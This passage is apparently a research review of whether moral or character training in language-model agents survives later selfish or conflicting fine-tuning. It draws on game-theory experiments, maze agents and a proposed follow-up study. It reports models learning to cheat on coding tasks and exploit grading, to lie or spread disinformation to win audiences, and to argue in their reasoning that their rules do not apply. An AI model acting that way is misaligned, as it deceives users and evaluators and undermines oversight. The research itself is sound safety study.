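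The result may not hold if the order of training is reversed, because the rewards differ in strength. The utilitarian reward favors cooperation by twice as much as the game reward favors defection, although the program's rescaling of rewards makes this difference hard to interpret. The deontological reward favors cooperation only when the opponent has just cooperated. An agent that always defects against tit-for-tat sees a cooperative last move in one prompt in five on average, so at first the reward can rarely correct its behavior. The game reward would give a cooperative agent a reason to defect in every prompt.

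### Selfish training of cooperative models

Piche and colleagues come closer to testing whether cooperation survives selfish training, because some of their models were cooperative before that training began. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models to play against themselves, with the agent's own points as the reward, in the prisoner's dilemma and in their two bargaining games, Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split. In all three games, every model ended at or near the score that two greedy players would get.

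The prisoner's dilemma was the only game in which all the models started above that score. In the two bargaining games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before their scores collapsed, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and went straight to greedy play. In Split No-Comm, the trained agents asked for as much as possible of every item, including items worth more to the other player. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands and then demanded all the coins.

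Piche and colleagues also trained selfish agents partly against earlier versions of themselves, which might have exposed them to more cooperative partners. All of these agents became greedy too. The table compares their average points per round with the scores for mutual greed and full cooperation.

| Game | Two greedy agents | After selfish training with earlier opponents | Full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
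| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1 | 1.0 | 3 |
| **Split No-Comm** | 82.5 | 83.5 | About 128 |
| **Trust-and-Split** | 27.5 | 29.0 | 50 |

Short-sighted scoring can't explain this collapse, because the training counted later rounds, with a discount factor of 0.9 or 0.96, so the agents could have benefited from lasting cooperation. Ordinary selfish training didn't produce it, whereas Advantage Alignment usually did with the same kind of model.

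The training did little to preserve the models' original behavior. In the prisoner's dilemma, the drift penalty was zero, and a small bonus for varied actions encouraged the agents to keep trying alternatives. In the bargaining games, the penalty was 0.001. The models' initial cooperation also came from their general training, not from a moral reward in these games. A model that had practiced cooperation for hundreds of episodes might have taken longer to change.

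Training to win can also make models less honest outside games. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) fine-tuned two eight-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model, playing 20 different people, chose between pairs of messages, and the winning messages became the training data. The prompts told the models to stay truthful.

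Harmful behavior increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and behavior. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5% under one training method and 6.6% under the other. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's disinformation on social media, which nearly tripled from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from 0.9% to at most 1.4%. These changes are much smaller than the collapse of cooperation in the games, probably because lying was only one of many ways to win over an audience, whereas defecting was the only way to earn more in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. El and Zou did not morally train their models first, so the experiment can't show whether doing so would have helped.

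### Goals that persist in mazes

The best evidence that early goals can last comes from agents that don't use language. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small vision networks to find a colored shape, such as a red cross, in an eight-by-eight maze. An agent received 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.1 for every other step. Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps.

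Twelve of the 108 agents trained on a single goal, and the other 96 trained on one goal and then a second. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which object it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would prefer in about 90% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. Features of the first goal also kept much of their value after the second stage. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds.

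Earlier goals also affected what agents learned later. When both goals were red, the agent's preference for red grew stronger in the second stage, and it learned much less about the new shape. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a value, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training changes those values only until the current goal is valuable enough.

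In a simplified version, all features start at 0, and training raises the goal's total value to 2 by changing its two features equally. Training on a blue diamond gives blue and diamond a value of 1 each. If the next goal is a red cross, red and cross also rise to 1, while blue and diamond stay at 1. If the next goal is a blue cross, it already has a value of 1 because it is blue. Training then adds only 0.5 to each feature, leaving blue at 1.5 and cross at 0.5.

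The full model adjusts for features that are easier to learn and for features that agents confuse. Brown and Young fitted it to 298 agents, including some trained with a distracting object in the maze. They measured the gap between its predictions and the agents' observed choices.

| Prediction based on | Error |
|---|---|
| **Both stages, in order** | 0.151 |
| **Both stages, ignoring their order** | 0.153 |
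| **The last stage only** | 0.204 |
| **Random choice** | 0.368 |

What an agent learned first clearly mattered, since ignoring it made the predictions worse. Accounting for the order of the stages improved the predictions little overall, but order had a strong effect for some pairs of goals that shared a feature.

The results may not carry over to cooperation because the second stage of training in the mazes rarely conflicted with the first. An agent learning to find red crosses usually had no blue diamond in the maze, so it lost nothing by continuing to value blue diamonds. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can cooperate in every round, and doing so always earns less than defecting. The maze results are therefore better evidence about what happens when a moral reward stops, or about games that the selfish training leaves out, than about the game it uses.

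The networks are also very different from language models. A maze agent begins with no skills, so its first goal shapes nearly everything it learns. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of text before moral fine-tuning begins. The Gemma agents made only 5,000 moves during that fine-tuning. The first stage in the mazes may be more like a language model's pre-training than its moral fine-tuning. Brown and Young also trained only one network for each sequence of goals and used one kind of task.

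### Later training against a model's values

The closest experiment with a language model used written rules of conduct instead of game payoffs. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, what they call character training on five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favor America. The last two made it easy to see whether the training worked, because the original model had neither preference.

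The experimenters first fine-tuned the model on documents about the rules and on example answers that followed them. They then used reinforcement learning, with another language model judging how well each answer obeyed the rules. Next, they trained the model to break a rule by rewarding it for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. As a control, they put the original model through only this last stage.

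| Model | Harmful answers after 60 steps | Harmful answers after 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| **No character training** | 82% | Similar to the character-trained models |
| **Character training first** | 60% | Similar to the control |
| **Character training first, then both rewards** | – | 65% |

The control had started at 8%. Character training therefore delayed the harmful behavior without preventing it. A model whose character training left out the rule against harm changed about as slowly, so the delay must have come from something more general about the earlier training than that rule.

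Continuing to reward the model for following the rules helped somewhat, but the model still gave harmful answers to most of the rewritten requests. One likely reason is that this reward applied to other prompts. The model could follow the rules on those prompts and break them whenever a request looked like a math problem, so it never had to balance the two rewards in a single answer.

In another version, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded cheating on coding tasks. The control's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models also learned to cheat. Adding questions about the rules to about a quarter of the training did not reduce the cheating.

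Some effects of character training persisted in behavior that the later training did not reward. After learning to cheat at coding, the character-trained models cheated about half as often as the control on short writing tasks with exploitable grading. After training on harmful requests, the control lied more on an honesty test, while the character-trained models barely changed. The preference for cheese mostly survived, but the preference for America often faded even when the later reward did not oppose it.

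Character training also changed how the models justified breaking their rules. When they gave harmful answers, they argued in 92% of their written reasoning that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the control. A developer could watch for such arguments, but not in the moral-reward experiment, where the Gemma agents answered in two tokens without written reasoning.

These results come from one model, with one round of character training for each of three versions of the rules. The later rewards were also unusually direct, because harmful requests in math form made the forbidden behavior a regular part of training. The results are still the best available indication of what selfish training might do to a moral agent, because the experiment put character training before the rewards, which is the right order, and included a control.

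Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result from OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They used 5% of a model's reinforcement learning to reward traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction in conversations. When they later fine-tuned the model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, it still scored higher on alignment tests than a baseline model and lost less of its earlier performance. They say more work is needed to isolate the sources of this resistance, so it may not come from the beneficial traits themselves.

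The two findings are compatible. Jagadeesh and colleagues measured broad behavior after training on bad medical advice, while the largest failures in the other experiment were in the behavior the later reward targeted. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that the effects of character training lasted in some earlier studies because the later reinforcement learning did not reward the opposite behavior.

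Even training that isn't meant to oppose a value can damage it. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) examined models that had learned compassion for animals. Fine-tuning them to be helpful lowered their compassion scores below those of the untrained base model, a large effect (1.12 standard deviations). Fine-tuning on coding did less harm, but the resulting scores did not differ significantly from the base model's, and they would have to be higher to show that the compassion training survived.

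By contrast, *Value Drifts* (2025) found that training Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on example answers generally established their values, and later training on preferences rarely changed them. Those results came from popular datasets, which were not designed to reverse particular values. With a dataset built to manipulate values, the outcome depended on the training algorithm, so developers can't assume that values established first will survive later training.

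There is weaker evidence that training for reasoning reduces cooperation. In the public goods games of *Corrupted by Reasoning*, the reasoning model o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4 of its 20 tokens, while Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7. But these models differ in many other ways, and the experiments did not compare the same model before and after it was trained to reason.

### The missing experiment

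A direct test would be to train agents on a moral reward, switch them to the game reward, and compare them with agents that skipped the moral stage. The control agents should first learn to give legal answers without being rewarded for either action. Otherwise they would spend much of the selfish stage learning the answer format, which could make moral training look less protective than it is.

Training another group of agents would show whether any delay in defecting came from the moral rule. Experimenters could reward these agents for answering "action1" in prompts with no payoffs and no other player, until they chose it as often as the moral agents did. If they then took just as long to start defecting under selfish training, the moral agents' delay would be only a habit of choosing that word.

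| Group | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral** | Utilitarian, deontological or combined reward | Game reward |
| **Control** | Reward for any legal answer | Game reward |
| **Word habit** | Reward for "action1" without a game | Game reward |

The main measurement would be the number of episodes before an agent defects in half of its moves. Experimenters should also record the defection rate throughout training, since a confident agent might cooperate for a long time and then suddenly start defecting. They should use the same reference model for the drift penalty in every group, and repeat the test without the penalty.

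If training counts payoffs from later rounds, the opponent should always cooperate rather than play tit-for-tat. A selfish agent could keep cooperating with a tit-for-tat opponent just to protect its own later payoffs, so its cooperation wouldn't show that the earlier moral training had lasted.

The experimenters would then test the agents, with random labels, in games that the selfish training did not use. The comparison is fairest when both groups defect equally often in the prisoner's dilemma, rather than after the same number of episodes. If the moral agents still contributed more to a public good, some of their moral training would have survived outside the game that taught them to defect. Testing them in Deadlock, where cooperating lowers the total payoff, would show whether they had kept a concern for others or only a habit of cooperating.

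The experimenters could bring back the moral reward after the selfish training. If the agents relearned cooperation faster than they first learned it, the selfish training probably suppressed the cooperative policy without erasing it.

The experiment would need a modest amount of compute. Piche and colleagues needed about six hours on one H100 graphics processor for each selfish run in the prisoner's dilemma. At six hours per stage, 40 two-stage runs, enough for 13 in each of the three groups, would take about 480 processor-hours.
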